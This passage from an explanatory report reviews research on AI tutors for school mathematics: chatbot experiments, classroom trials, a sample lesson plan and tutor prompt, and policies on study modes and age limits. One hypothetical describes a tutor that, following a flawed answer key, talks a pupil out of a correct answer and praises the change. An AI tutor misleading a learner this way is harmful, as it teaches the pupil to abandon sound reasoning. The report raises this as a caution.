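| General explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
| Personalised explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| Guiding questions | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

On the related questions, the guiding-questions group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so they weren't looking for one. But the difference was barely significant (p = .048), so a replication might find a smaller effect or none.

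The four groups did not differ significantly on the other two questions. All of them did much better on the missing-side question, which nobody had practised, than they had on the river problem, where the average was 15%. Some of that rise would probably have happened without teaching, because the researchers had kept only people who got the river problem wrong, and some of those people had presumably made a careless mistake and would do better on a second try.

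Adding a personalised explanation to the general one did not detectably improve scores, perhaps because the two overlapped too much. Neither kind of explanation reliably led to higher scores than seeing the correct equation, although participants who received explanations rated their feedback as more helpful. Here too, students' opinions of the help were a poor guide to what they had learned.

The guiding-questions group took about six minutes longer than the other groups, who spent a little over two minutes on each problem. With six more minutes, the other groups could have done nearly three more problems, which would have doubled their practice. Nobody has tested whether that would have worked as well as the guiding questions. The guiding-questions group didn't seem to mind the extra time, though. They found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the explanation groups did,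 and were less likely to say it took too much effort.

### Why the questions may have helped

Asher and colleagues think students learn most when they try a problem, make a mistake, get help and then succeed. The chat was the only kind of feedback that gave participants another try. Among participants who used the chat, each corrected mistake was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher on the related questions, after adjusting for the number of problems they got right first time. But people who learn faster would both correct more mistakes and do better on the test, so this doesn't prove that correcting mistakes caused the higher scores.

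Unlike the explanations, the chat also broke the problem into smaller questions, responded to each person's reasoning and had a friendly tone. A simple program that made people try again, with prewritten questions for common mistakes, might have much the same effect. The chat cost about 12 cents per participant, which is cheap for one session but adds up for a school system.

The researchers expect guiding questions to help most when a problem is too hard for a student alone but manageable in smaller pieces. A student who can already set up the gate problem only needs to know whether the equation is right. A student who doesn't know what a perimeter is will probably need to be taught that before the questions can help.

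### Tutors that teach types of problem

Some researchers have built tutors that teach schemas, or types of problem, but have mostly tested the tutors' solutions rather than what students learn.

Dixit and Oates (2024), in *SBI-RAG*, trained a small model to sort word problems into six types, three for adding and subtracting and three for multiplying and dividing. Anna's stickers would count as a "difference" problem. The model chose the right type 97% of the time. The system then looks up notes on that type and passes them to a language model, Llama 3.1, which writes a solution.

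The system's best score for reasoning quality was 0.588, compared with 0.491 for GPT-4. Language models acting as judges also preferred its solutions. No teachers or students took part. Solutions organised by type may well be easier to learn from, but to show that, researchers would have to give them to students and test the students on new problems.

For a master's thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, Nkem-Eze (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of an AI-Assisted COMPS Tutor for Students*, built a tutor called Nutikas for young pupils with special educational needs. It uses a method that teaches one general equation for each family of problems. For comparisons, the equation is

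bigger amount = smaller amount + difference.

Anna has the bigger amount, 12, and the difference is 4, so the pupil writes 12 = ? + 4. The pupil has to decide who has more before choosing an operation, which avoids the mistake of adding just because the problem says "more". The tutor helps by asking questions about the story.

Nkem-Eze tested three models on 120 addition and subtraction problems. All three got at least 99.2% of the answers right, but they were less reliable at filling in the general equation as the method requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 98.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 91.7% and GPT-4.1 85.0%. Most of the errors were in the sign of a change. For example, if a boy has 12 stickers and gives away 5, the method subtracts the change from the start, and the change should be entered as 5. If a model enters −5 instead, a pupil who follows the equation will calculate 12 − (−5)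 = 17. The model can still give the correct answer, 7, so checking its answers won't catch the error.

Two pupils and one teacher tried Nutikas. The pupils' ratings suggested that it was reasonably easy to use, but no one tested what they had learned. In small studies, earlier computer tutors that used the same method without a language model improved struggling pupils' work on word problems. These results make the method promising, but they are not evidence that a language model can deliver it as well.

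Other word-problem tutors have also done well in tests that didn't measure students' learning. In *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024), a language model writes the script for a tutoring conversation in advance and a program controls how the conversation proceeds. This worked better than giving GPT-4 instructions and letting it tutor freely, but the student was another language model. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, asked people with teaching experience to compare a model with human tutors teaching grade-school word problems, without saying which was which. The raters scored the model higher for engagement, empathy, conciseness and how well it broke problems into steps. These ratings may reflect how pleasant the tutor was rather than how well it taught.

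### Would it work for children?

The experiment with fences is only indirect evidence about children. Its participants were beginners at this kind of problem, as many pupils are, but they were adults who could read the questions easily and were paid to take part. The dog daycare conversation worked because the participant explained the mistake in a full sentence. In a large American trial of an AI tutor in middle schools, however, most of the pupils' messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested replies, according to Asher and colleagues. If a child types only "x + 2y", the tutor can't tell whether the child misunderstood the gate or the rectangle.

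The adults also took the test immediately after practising, whereas a teacher needs to know whether pupils can still set up the equation a week later, in a problem that isn't about fences. Guiding questions showed no benefit on the combined question, which suggests that they taught these particular equations more than a general way of setting up problems. But three problems in 13 minutes is very little practice, and a longer course might do more.

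Having to attempt the problem before help arrives probably does suit children. This requirement doesn't depend on the model's skill, and it prevents the shortcut that seems to have harmed the Turkish students. The sketch box may also be worth copying, but the researchers didn't score the sketches and all four groups drew them, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

### Problems that need real-world judgement

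To solve the fencing problems, people have to think about a situation, but they don't need any everyday knowledge that the text leaves out. For example, the text of the dog daycare problem includes the fact that the gate needs no fencing. Each problem has one correct equation, which a program can check. The Taiwanese problems were closer to daily life, but the test included tasks that also have definite answers, such as making a six-sided die and deciding whether a triangle is possible.

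A tutor like the one in the experiment could do harm on a problematic problem if its answer key contained the routine answer. Suppose the key gives 10 as the number of 30 cm strips needed to make a 3-metre banner, and a pupil who has thought about the overlaps answers "at least 11". The program marks this wrong, and the tutor, which has instructions to lead the pupil to the correct answer, asks how many times 30 goes into 300. After a few questions the pupil changes the answer to 10, and the tutor praises the change.

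If the answer key said "at least 11, because the strips overlap", the same tutor could ask a pupil who wrote 10 what happens where two strips meet. The Flemish interviews used similar prompting, but no published study seems to have tried it with a language model. A fair test would pair routine and problematic problems, as Greer and Verschaffel did, and have pupils solve new ones afterwards without the tutor. The routine problems are needed because pupils who have just learned to look for a catch may start to see one where there is none.

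## Do AI tutors raise mathematics scores in schools?

AI tutors have raised mathematics scores in some schools, but in Britain and the United States the gains have been small or too small to detect. The largest gain came from Sierra Leone, where teachers planned whole lessons around the model. Five studies of four programmes show the range:

| Programme | Students | Use | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
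| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Struggling students in 18 middle schools | About 30 minutes of practice a week, over two years | Usual remedial lessons | 0.06 SD higher a year |
| Eedi, Britain, 2025 | 165, aged 13 to 15 | An hour a week for 7 weeks | Prewritten hints or a human tutor | 66% right on the next topic, against 56% with hints and 61% with a human tutor |
| Eedi, Britain, 2026 | 1,179, aged 12 to 15 | About half an hour a week for 10 weeks | Standard practice material or a human tutor | No gain on a standardised test |
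| Gemini Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | 1,763, aged 13 or older | About 15 hours over 8 weeks | Usual lessons | 0.26 SD higher |
| Goblins, Arizona | 6,000 in middle school | At least two problems a week for a year | Similar students who used it less or not at all | 0.11 SD higher |

In every study except the one in Arizona, researchers used chance to decide who got the tutor.

### A small gain in Tennessee, probably from practice

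Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, an online learning platform. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe a trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in the remedial lessons that students below grade level already attended, which were daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The platform gave each student exercises based on their latest score on MAP, a test the district gives three times a year. Khanmigo offered hints and asked questions but did not supply answers.

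The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, with teacher-led practice and worksheets. In 14 of the 18 schools, they also used practice software without a chatbot.

Students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more a year on the MAP test, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. This two-year average was only marginally significant. The extra gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. These figures include students who stopped using the program because they had improved enough to leave the remedial lessons. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a student who stayed for the whole second year gained about 0.14 SD.

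Khan Academy seems to produce similar gains without an AI tutor. Each hour of practice in the trial corresponded to a gain of about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of the platform used the same test without Khanmigo and estimated gains of 0.005 SD an hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that practised most efficiently. Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week scored higher at the end of term. After the researchers accounted for skills mastered, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better than those who chatted less.

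The trial gave students the practice and the tutor together, so it can't show exactly what the tutor added. Stanford SCALE's research review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) summarises a companion experiment in the same district that better isolates the tutor's effect. Nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 practised on the same mathematics platform, some with an AI tutor and some without. Those with the tutor worked more slowly, completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. The tutor helped only when students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, and then only on material they had practised.

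A small gain may still be worth having if it is cheap. The schools already staffed the remedial lessons, so they paid only for the program's licence, about $15 per student a year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per student.

### Few students asked for help

Oreopoulos and Low also matched the messages of 563 students in the second year with records of their exercises. Nearly all of these students (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages involved little mathematical thinking:

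| Type of message | Share | Example, reworded by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off topic | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

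The short answers are hard to interpret. Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, so a student who types "6 x 8" may be cooperating fully or doing the minimum.

The students faced few practical obstacles to asking the tutor for help. They worked in supervised lessons, and the tutor's button was next to the button for the next question. On 29 January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote after a mistake. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders have since called the tutor "a non-event" for most students and noted that students often struggled to put their questions into words.

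This is probably a particular obstacle with word problems, because a student like Leo, who adds when he sees "more", can't ask about a mistake he hasn't noticed.

### Help after a wrong answer

On Eedi, the British mathematics platform, students don't have to ask for help, because they get it whenever they answer a question wrongly. In the 2025 trial that Eedi ran with Google, 91 students got a prewritten hint. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and chance decided each time whether this was a human or LearnLM, whose messages a human approved or edited before the student saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives these results:

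| Help after a mistake | Right on a second try at the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human approval | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second try is an easy test because the tutor had just discussed the same question. Performance on the next topic is better evidence of learning, but LearnLM's lead over human tutors there is uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-point advantage for the human tutors to a 12.4-point advantage for LearnLM. Students in the tutoring group also switched between the two kinds of tutor, so the trial can't show what a whole term with either one would do. Eedi described the findings as "signposts, not conclusions" in *Launched*, an announcement of its next trial.

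The 2026 trial was designed to answer these questions. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered the plan in advance. Each student would get one kind of help for the whole term, and the main outcome would be Star Maths, a standardised test that Eedi does not produce. There were four groups:

- Students in the standard group watched videos and did practice questions after a mistake.
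- Students in the human group chatted with an expert tutor.
- Students in the first AI group chatted with a model whose messages a human approved.
- Students in the second AI group had the same supervised model, which also received a summary of their past mistakes and work habits.

According to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), students who chatted with any tutor, human or AI, got similar follow-up questions right 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 43% in the standard group. But among the 916 students who took Star Maths before and after the trial, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as the standard group, and those with human tutors scored slightly lower. Summaries of students' past mistakes also made little difference, perhaps because the model already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer.

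Scores probably stayed flat because tutored students covered less material in more depth. If a student makes three mistakes in a 30-minute lesson and spends five minutes chatting with the tutor about each, half the lesson goes to three questions. The chats may help with those questions without raising the student's score on a test of the whole curriculum.

The trial's result is evidence against a large gain over one term, but the trial could have missed a small one. Its ten lessons of about half an hour gave students five to six hours of practice. At the rate in Tennessee, that much practice would raise scores by about 0.04 SD in total, and the difference between two kinds of help is probably smaller. Brazão calculated that the planned trial had less than a 60% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups, the largest groups in the trial.

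The 74 also reports that tutoring of either kind seemed to help girls slightly and may have set boys back. Differences like this often arise by chance when researchers split a sample into smaller groups, so the result needs retesting.

### Lessons built around Gemini

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, describes a trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Gemini was part of the lesson rather than a separate source of help. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini mode that leads students through a topic with questions. All the teachers received the same one-day training before learning which of their classes would use it.

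The classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Each lesson went like this:

1. The teacher introduced the aims of the lesson and checked what students already knew.
2. Students worked on the topic with Gemini in pairs, starting from a prompt the teacher had written. One typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions.
3. The class discussed what they had learned.
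4. The teacher summed up the main points.

Students in these classes gained 0.258 SD more than students in the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 48 classes, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Of the 1,763 students, 1,423 took both the pre-test and the post-test.

Students also used the tutor much as its designers intended. A Gemini model classified 97.4% of messages as on topic and only 5% of conversations, weighted by length, as focused on getting the answer. About three quarters of the tutor's messages asked a guiding question, and only 2.1% gave a direct solution.

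The gain can't be credited to Gemini alone, because students in the Gemini classes also had devices, a partner, a planned discussion and a teacher who had prepared for that format. A field worker at each school charged the tablets and dealt with technical problems. The researchers describe the teachers' work as essential to the result. To measure Gemini's own contribution, they would have needed a third group of classes with the same paired lessons but no model.

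### Regular users in Arizona

Goblins is a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor that can chat, draw on a virtual whiteboard and speak. In the 2025–26 school year, about 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it, and their teachers chose which problems to assign. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end standardised test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equates this to about three extra months of learning.

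But students were not randomly assigned to practise regularly, and those who did may have been more motivated to begin with. The small amount of practice is another reason for caution. Two problems a week come to a little over 50 in a year. At five minutes each, that is about four hours, which in Tennessee corresponded to a gain of about 0.03 SD. Many regular users will have done more than this minimum, but only 6% of the students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

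The more useful finding may be that half of the students reached two problems a week, since students often ignore educational software. Teachers' control over the assignments may have helped, and so may the spoken conversation, which was available in English, Spanish and six other languages.

### Why the results differ

The gain from an AI tutor depends on what the comparison students were doing. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the comparison classes had their usual lessons. The gain was similar in Ghana, where a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 SD across 11 schools, according to Oreopoulos and Low. In Tennessee, most of the comparison schools already used practice software.

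The standard group in Eedi's trial also used Eedi, so the AI tutor had to improve on a programme that probably already worked. Eedi reports that an earlier version, without this AI tutor, raised scores by 0.30 SD over two years. Similarly, the Turkish students whose chatbot gave only hints were compared with classmates who had notes and a textbook, and they did no better on the exam.

Students also had different reasons to write to the tutor. Writing to Khanmigo was optional, and many students in Tennessee moved on to the next exercise instead. On Eedi, the conversation began after a student made a mistake. In Sierra Leone, it was the main activity of the lesson, and students shared a screen with a partner while a teacher walked around the room. Opening Khanmigo's chat automatically changed nothing, so it may matter more that another person expects the student to take part. But getting students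 to use a tutor doesn't guarantee that they learn more. In a study of a reading platform in American elementary schools, human tutors encouraged students to use the software more, but achievement did not rise.

It is less clear how much human supervision adds. Eedi's tutors left most of LearnLM's messages unchanged, and students in Sierra Leone gained without anyone checking Gemini's messages first. None of these trials compared the same AI tutor with and without supervision. Eedi considers supervision too expensive to expand. In September 2026 it began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI writes to them directly and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong. In a planned trial, registered as *Bridging the Gap*, a human tutor joins when a student asks for one.

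People can also use AI to support human tutors instead of supervising AI tutors. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors as they chat with students. Students whose tutors had these suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was up to 9 points for students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Tutors with the suggestions were also more likely to ask students to explain their thinking.

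Eedi's finding that AI and human tutors were about equal also seems to conflict with the Cambridge University Press & Assessment study, which found one-to-one teaching by a person more effective. One possible reason is that Eedi's human tutors worked by text, so they couldn't see a student's face or hear a pause and missed some signs of confusion that a teacher in the room would notice.

In Sierra Leone, students who started at a higher level gained more from the Gemini lessons. The benefit rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation that a student was ahead at the start. If that pattern holds across the range, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06 SD. The researchers suspect that lower motivation, weaker reading and less familiarity with computers held weaker students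 back. Reading could be an even greater obstacle with word problems, since a student who can't follow the problem may not follow the tutor's explanation either.

All the students in the Tennessee trial were behind when they entered, which may partly explain the small gain. The researchers found no clear difference in gains between weaker and stronger students within that group, but their data could have shown only a large difference.

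Gains tend to look larger on tests that resemble the practice. Eedi's students did much better on similar questions straight after a chat but no better on a broad test weeks later. In Sierra Leone, half of the test questions covered topics taught during the trial, and half covered wider and earlier material. The MAP test in Tennessee was broad, but the platform also used MAP scores to choose each student's exercises, so the practice may have suited that test especially well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which has no link to the platform.

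Eedi's expert human tutors did not raise Star Maths scores in this trial either, although good one-to-one tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 SD on average. The short trial and the restriction of help to students who had made mistakes may therefore explain the lack of improvement better than any weakness particular to AI.

### How strong is the evidence?

Few studies of AI in education can show whether it causes learning. By the end of June 2026, Stanford's collection contained 1,686 papers, and Walker and colleagues judged that 52 of them, about 3%, gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the rest did not set out to test cause and effect, and others tried but did not give strong evidence. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and only 32 gave strong evidence. A language model did part of the screening, so the researchers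 may have missed some good studies.

Even these 52 studies provide little evidence about school mathematics. Most of the recent ones took place outside schools, and they measured learning in science or computing more often than in mathematics. Only five of the new studies tested tools with students in American schools. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, but that neither use improves learning consistently. They found no evidence yet on whether gains last, and the American studies that successfully followed up with students did so three days to a week later.

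Adak and colleagues, who reviewed work on AI tutors in all subjects up to August 2026, found a similar shortage. Of the 88 studies they coded, 87.5% evaluated how well the tutor taught, for example by rating its replies, while 38.6% measured what happened to the student or the task afterwards. Only nine studies combined an estimate of what the student knows, a reply based on that estimate, an explicit teaching strategy and a measure of the outcome. They conclude that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how the tutor teaches, how much students engage with it and how researchers measure the result.

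The trials in this section are therefore among the better evidence, though companies had a stake in several of them. Google helped run the trials of LearnLM and Gemini, and Eedi tested its own platform. Some features reduce the risk of bias. In Sierra Leone, an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Eedi published a disappointing result for its own platform. The Stanford review covers papers up to June 2026, so it does not include the two-year Khanmigo trial, Eedi's larger trial or the Goblins study.

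### No separate results for word problems

None of these studies appears to report separate results for word problems or mathematical modelling. Oreopoulos and Low give scores for the whole MAP test, which covers algebra, number, geometry and statistics. Students in Sierra Leone received a single score for topics that ranged from fractions to simple equations. The reported results for Star Maths and Arizona's year-end test are also overall scores.

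An overall score can fail to show that a student has become better or worse at word problems. Suppose a test has 40 questions, including 8 word problems, and a student gets 4 of the word problems and 24 of the other questions right, for a score of 28. If tutoring teaches the student to solve 6 of the word problems, but they lose two marks elsewhere because they spend less time on other topics, the score is still 28.

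To show that students had learned to picture situations, a study would also have to test them on problems such as the planks or the rope and report those scores separately.

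## How can a teacher use a model so that students still do the thinking?

Students keep doing the thinking if they attempt each problem on paper first, get help from the model only on that attempt, and finish with a question they answer alone. No study has tested a whole word-problem lesson built this way. The experiments mostly tested these steps separately, often with adults or on other kinds of mathematics.

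### Which choices have evidence behind them?

| Choice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Have the tutor step in after each mistake | Adults questioned by a chatbot after each mistake did 0.24 SD better on similar problems than adults who read explanations | Tested with adults |
| Have students correct the model's answers | Taiwanese pupils who did this improved, but not clearly more than another class | Tested, result unclear |
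| Require an attempt before any help | Adults who could ask a chatbot for answers at any time later did worse than those who had to try first | Inferred |
| Give the tutor the checked solution | Models located students' mistakes better with one, but nobody has compared what students learn | Inferred |
| Keep a human check where the situation matters | Models often give the routine answer to problematic problems | Inferred |
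| End with a question done alone | Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot did not notice | Inferred |
| Require a sketch | Every group in the fence experiment drew one, so it couldn't show whether sketching helped | Untested |

The Khanmigo trial found that few students ask for help, so it matters that a tutor steps in without being asked. Eedi's tutor opens only after a wrong answer, addresses only that difficulty, and then returns the student to the lesson.

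Opening the chat automatically is probably not enough, since it made no detectable difference with Khanmigo. In the companion Tennessee experiment, the tutor helped when students had to answer correctly before moving on. According to Chalkbeat, that tutor appeared without students asking for it, and students scored slightly higher on a quiz without AI a week later.

### A 45-minute lesson

Suppose a teacher has 28 students aged 13 and wants them to practise deciding what a division means. She gives them four problems about a museum trip:

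1. A ticket costs £12. How much do 130 students pay altogether?
2. The 130 students travel in minibuses with 12 seats each. How many minibuses do they need?
3. In a workshop, a student cuts a 126 cm ribbon into 12 equal pieces. How long is each piece?
4. The museum has 130 paintings in 12 rooms. How many paintings hang in the first room?

The ticket and ribbon problems are standard, with answers of £1,560 and 10.5 cm. The ribbon problem is included to catch students who think every division needs rounding. For the minibuses, 130 ÷ 12 is about 10.83. Ten minibuses would leave 10 students behind, so the school needs 11. The last problem has no answer, because the rooms can hold different numbers of paintings.

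| Minutes | What students do | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Hear the rules | Off |
| 3–15 | Try all four problems alone on paper | Off |
| 15–25 | Type in their answers and work on mistakes with the tutor | On |
| 25–35 | Correct printed answers from the model | Off |
| 35–40 | Discuss the problems as a class | Off |
| 40–45 | Answer two new questions alone | Off |

The teacher starts by telling students that a problem may have no answer, and that a good explanation of why it has none earns full marks. A warning alone barely helped the Japanese pupils, so the marks may matter more than the warning.

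#### Before students see any answer

For each problem, students draw the situation and write down what the answer will count or measure. Then they calculate, give an answer with its unit and write one sentence checking it against the story. They have three minutes per problem.

For the minibus problem, a student might draw ten full boxes and ten people standing outside. Under the drawing she writes "number of minibuses", 130 ÷ 12 = 10.83, "11 minibuses" and "11 × 12 = 132, so everyone has a seat". If another student writes "10.83 minibuses", the teacher can see that he calculated correctly but did not go on to interpret the result.

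#### What the teacher tells the tutor

The teacher pastes in the four problems with her own answers and reasons, followed by instructions such as these:

- Wait until the student has typed an answer to all four problems. If one is missing, ask for an attempt.
- Say which answers are right. Then take the first wrong one and ask a single short question about the story. Don't give the answer or name the operation.
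- Accept a different answer if the student supports it with a sensible assumption. If you can't tell, send the student to the teacher.
- After six replies on one problem, give the answer and explain it. Then ask the student to explain it in their own words.
- When all four answers are right, stop.

Students type in all four answers because a student who is confidently wrong about the minibus problem would not ask for help with it. If he types 10.83, the tutor might ask how many students ten full minibuses carry. The adults in the fence experiment spent about four and a half minutes on each problem, so ten minutes is enough for about two conversations.

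The third instruction matters in the minibus problem. A student may point out that a teacher has to sit in each one. That leaves 11 seats for students, so 11 minibuses carry only 121 of them and the school needs 12 minibuses. The teacher should put this answer in the key too.

Most of these instructions are adapted from those in *Turning Errors into Successes*. Unlike the tutor in that experiment, an ordinary chatbot has to mark the answers and count the replies itself, and it may lose count or accept a wrong answer. The teacher should test it beforehand by typing "10 minibuses" and "11 paintings", then begging for the solution.

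#### Criticising the model's answers

Next, students close their laptops and get a sheet with four solutions written by the model, two right and two wrong. The wrong ones might give 10 minibuses, because "we drop the decimal", and 11 paintings, because "10.83 rounds up". Current models may not make these mistakes, so the teacher can ask the model for wrong solutions.

Each student ticks the lines that fit the story, corrects those that don't and puts a question mark beside anything unclear. Groups of three then compare their marks. The sheet needs to include some correct answers too, or students may become warier of everything the model writes, as the Estonian students did.

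In the class discussion, the teacher can write 10.83 minibuses and 10.5 cm side by side and ask why only one of them needs rounding. For the paintings, she can ask what else students would need to know.

#### Reading the results

The lesson ends with two questions that use the same division, 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5. A baker has 100 rolls and puts 8 in each bag. How many full bags can she make? A gardener shares 100 litres of water equally among 8 barrels. How much goes into each? The answers are 12 bags and 12.5 litres.

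| Bags | Litres | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.5 | The student went back to the story both times |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | The student calculated and stopped |
| 13 | 12.5 or 13 | The student learned from the minibuses to round up |
| 12 | 12 | The student drops the remainder whatever the story |

Suppose 8 of the 28 students solve the minibus problem on paper, 26 get it right after using the tutor, and 15 solve the bags problem at the end. The second result mostly shows that the tutor can lead students to an answer. The third is better evidence of learning, although the bags problem may be easier than the minibus problem.

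A teacher could ask two new questions a week later to check whether the learning lasted. To find out whether the chatbot helped, a teacher with two similar classes could have one use it and give the other ten more minutes of paper practice. With so few students, only a large difference between the classes would be meaningful.

### Signs of over-reliance

In an NPR/Ipsos poll described in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it makes it harder to judge what students know. Several signs are visible without any software, but each can have an innocent explanation:

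| Sign | Another possible explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice scores but weak unassisted ones | Nerves, or a harder test | Set a practice problem again with new numbers |
| Answers without a sketch or units | The student works in their head | Ask the student to draw the situation |
| Long problems finished very quickly | The student has seen the type before | Ask why one step is there |
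| Several students with the same odd mistake | They worked together | Run the problem through a chatbot |
| Chats that open with a copied question | The student doesn't know how to ask for help | Ask what the student has tried |
| Blank answers once the chatbot is gone | The student is tired or short of time | Give a small hint and see if the student starts |

The gap between a student's practice and unassisted scores is probably the most useful sign of reliance, because it measures what the teacher cares about. Asking students whether they rely on the chatbot is less useful, since those whose learning had suffered in the Turkish experiment didn't realise it. A single sign justifies a short conversation with the student but not an accusation.

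### What the British government expects of products

Schools in England can compare a product with the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of safety standards last updated on 19 January 2026. They are guidance, mainly for companies that sell to schools. Their rules on answers are close to the lesson above:

- Products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default.
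- They should ask for a first step or an explanation, then offer hints and gradually add detail.
- They should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt.
- Leaving the coaching mode for one that gives answers more readily should take extra effort or a teacher's approval.

The department allows some exceptions, such as for reviewing what students already know. It also expects products to report to teachers when students leave the thinking to the product, for example by pasting in text or clicking a button that reveals the solution. According to Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), the rules on answers reflect the "schools mode" that pupils asked for.

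The rules fit the evidence that students lose most when they get answers without trying the problem. But they deal more with when a product gives an answer than with whether the answer makes sense in the situation the problem describes. A tutor could follow every rule and still lead a student from "11 minibuses" back to 10.83.

The standards also rule out flattery and phrases such as "I think", except in limited role-play. The tutor in the fence experiment had instructions to congratulate people enthusiastically, and told one participant, "I see your thinking!" An English school would need to change this style, and nobody knows whether the friendly tone contributed to the gains.

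### Can students leave a study mode?

Companies now offer modes that guide students instead of answering at once, but students can usually switch them off. ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI designed it with college students in mind, and it works through written instructions to the model, much like the teacher's instructions above.

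OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* says that the mode sometimes gives a direct answer. A student can also turn study mode off by deleting the word "Study" from the message box.

In August 2026 OpenAI added a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that can direct teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework. Parents who link their account to their child's can also have new chats start in study mode, either always or at set hours. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists both settings as off by default.

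Google's Gemini has a similar mode called Guided Learning. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the school version in January 2026 and found the mode easy to leave. Gemini would then complete homework on request, according to Torney in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*.

| Arrangement | What keeps the student in | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
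| Ordinary ChatGPT account | Nothing | Turn study mode off |
| Teenager's account with study hours | New chats start in study mode | Use an older chat, a Project or a custom GPT, or unlink the accounts, which alerts the parent |
| University or school workspace that requires study mode | ChatGPT applies it automatically | Use a Project or a custom GPT |
| Gemini Guided Learning | Very little | Switch to ordinary Gemini |

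A study mode can't stop a student with a phone from opening a different chatbot. In Sierra Leone, where students used the study mode Guided Learning with a partner and a teacher in the room, few conversations focused on getting the answer. A study mode therefore seems to work better in a supervised lesson than as a way to keep students from getting answers to their homework.

### How old should students be?

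The companies set different age limits. Since August 2026, Google has offered Gemini in its Classroom software to students of all ages. It is on by default in districts that already allowed students to use Gemini. Jiang (2026) reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that Microsoft's Copilot is off until a district turns it on, and that only students aged 13 or over can then use it. Anthropic bars minors from Claude.

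Some districts have gone further. On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from its programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (about age 13). It covers nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* describes five supervised pilots that at most 50,000 high-school students can join. Students in the mathematics pilot will use Edia, a tutor that coaches them step by step, for 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not grade with it.

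Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its students, an estimated 378,000 (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Previously, students aged 13 and over could use it under supervision after a lesson on responsible use. The block also covers school accounts on students' own devices, but the district can't otherwise stop students from using AI on those devices. Committees in both cities are due to finish their work in April 2027.

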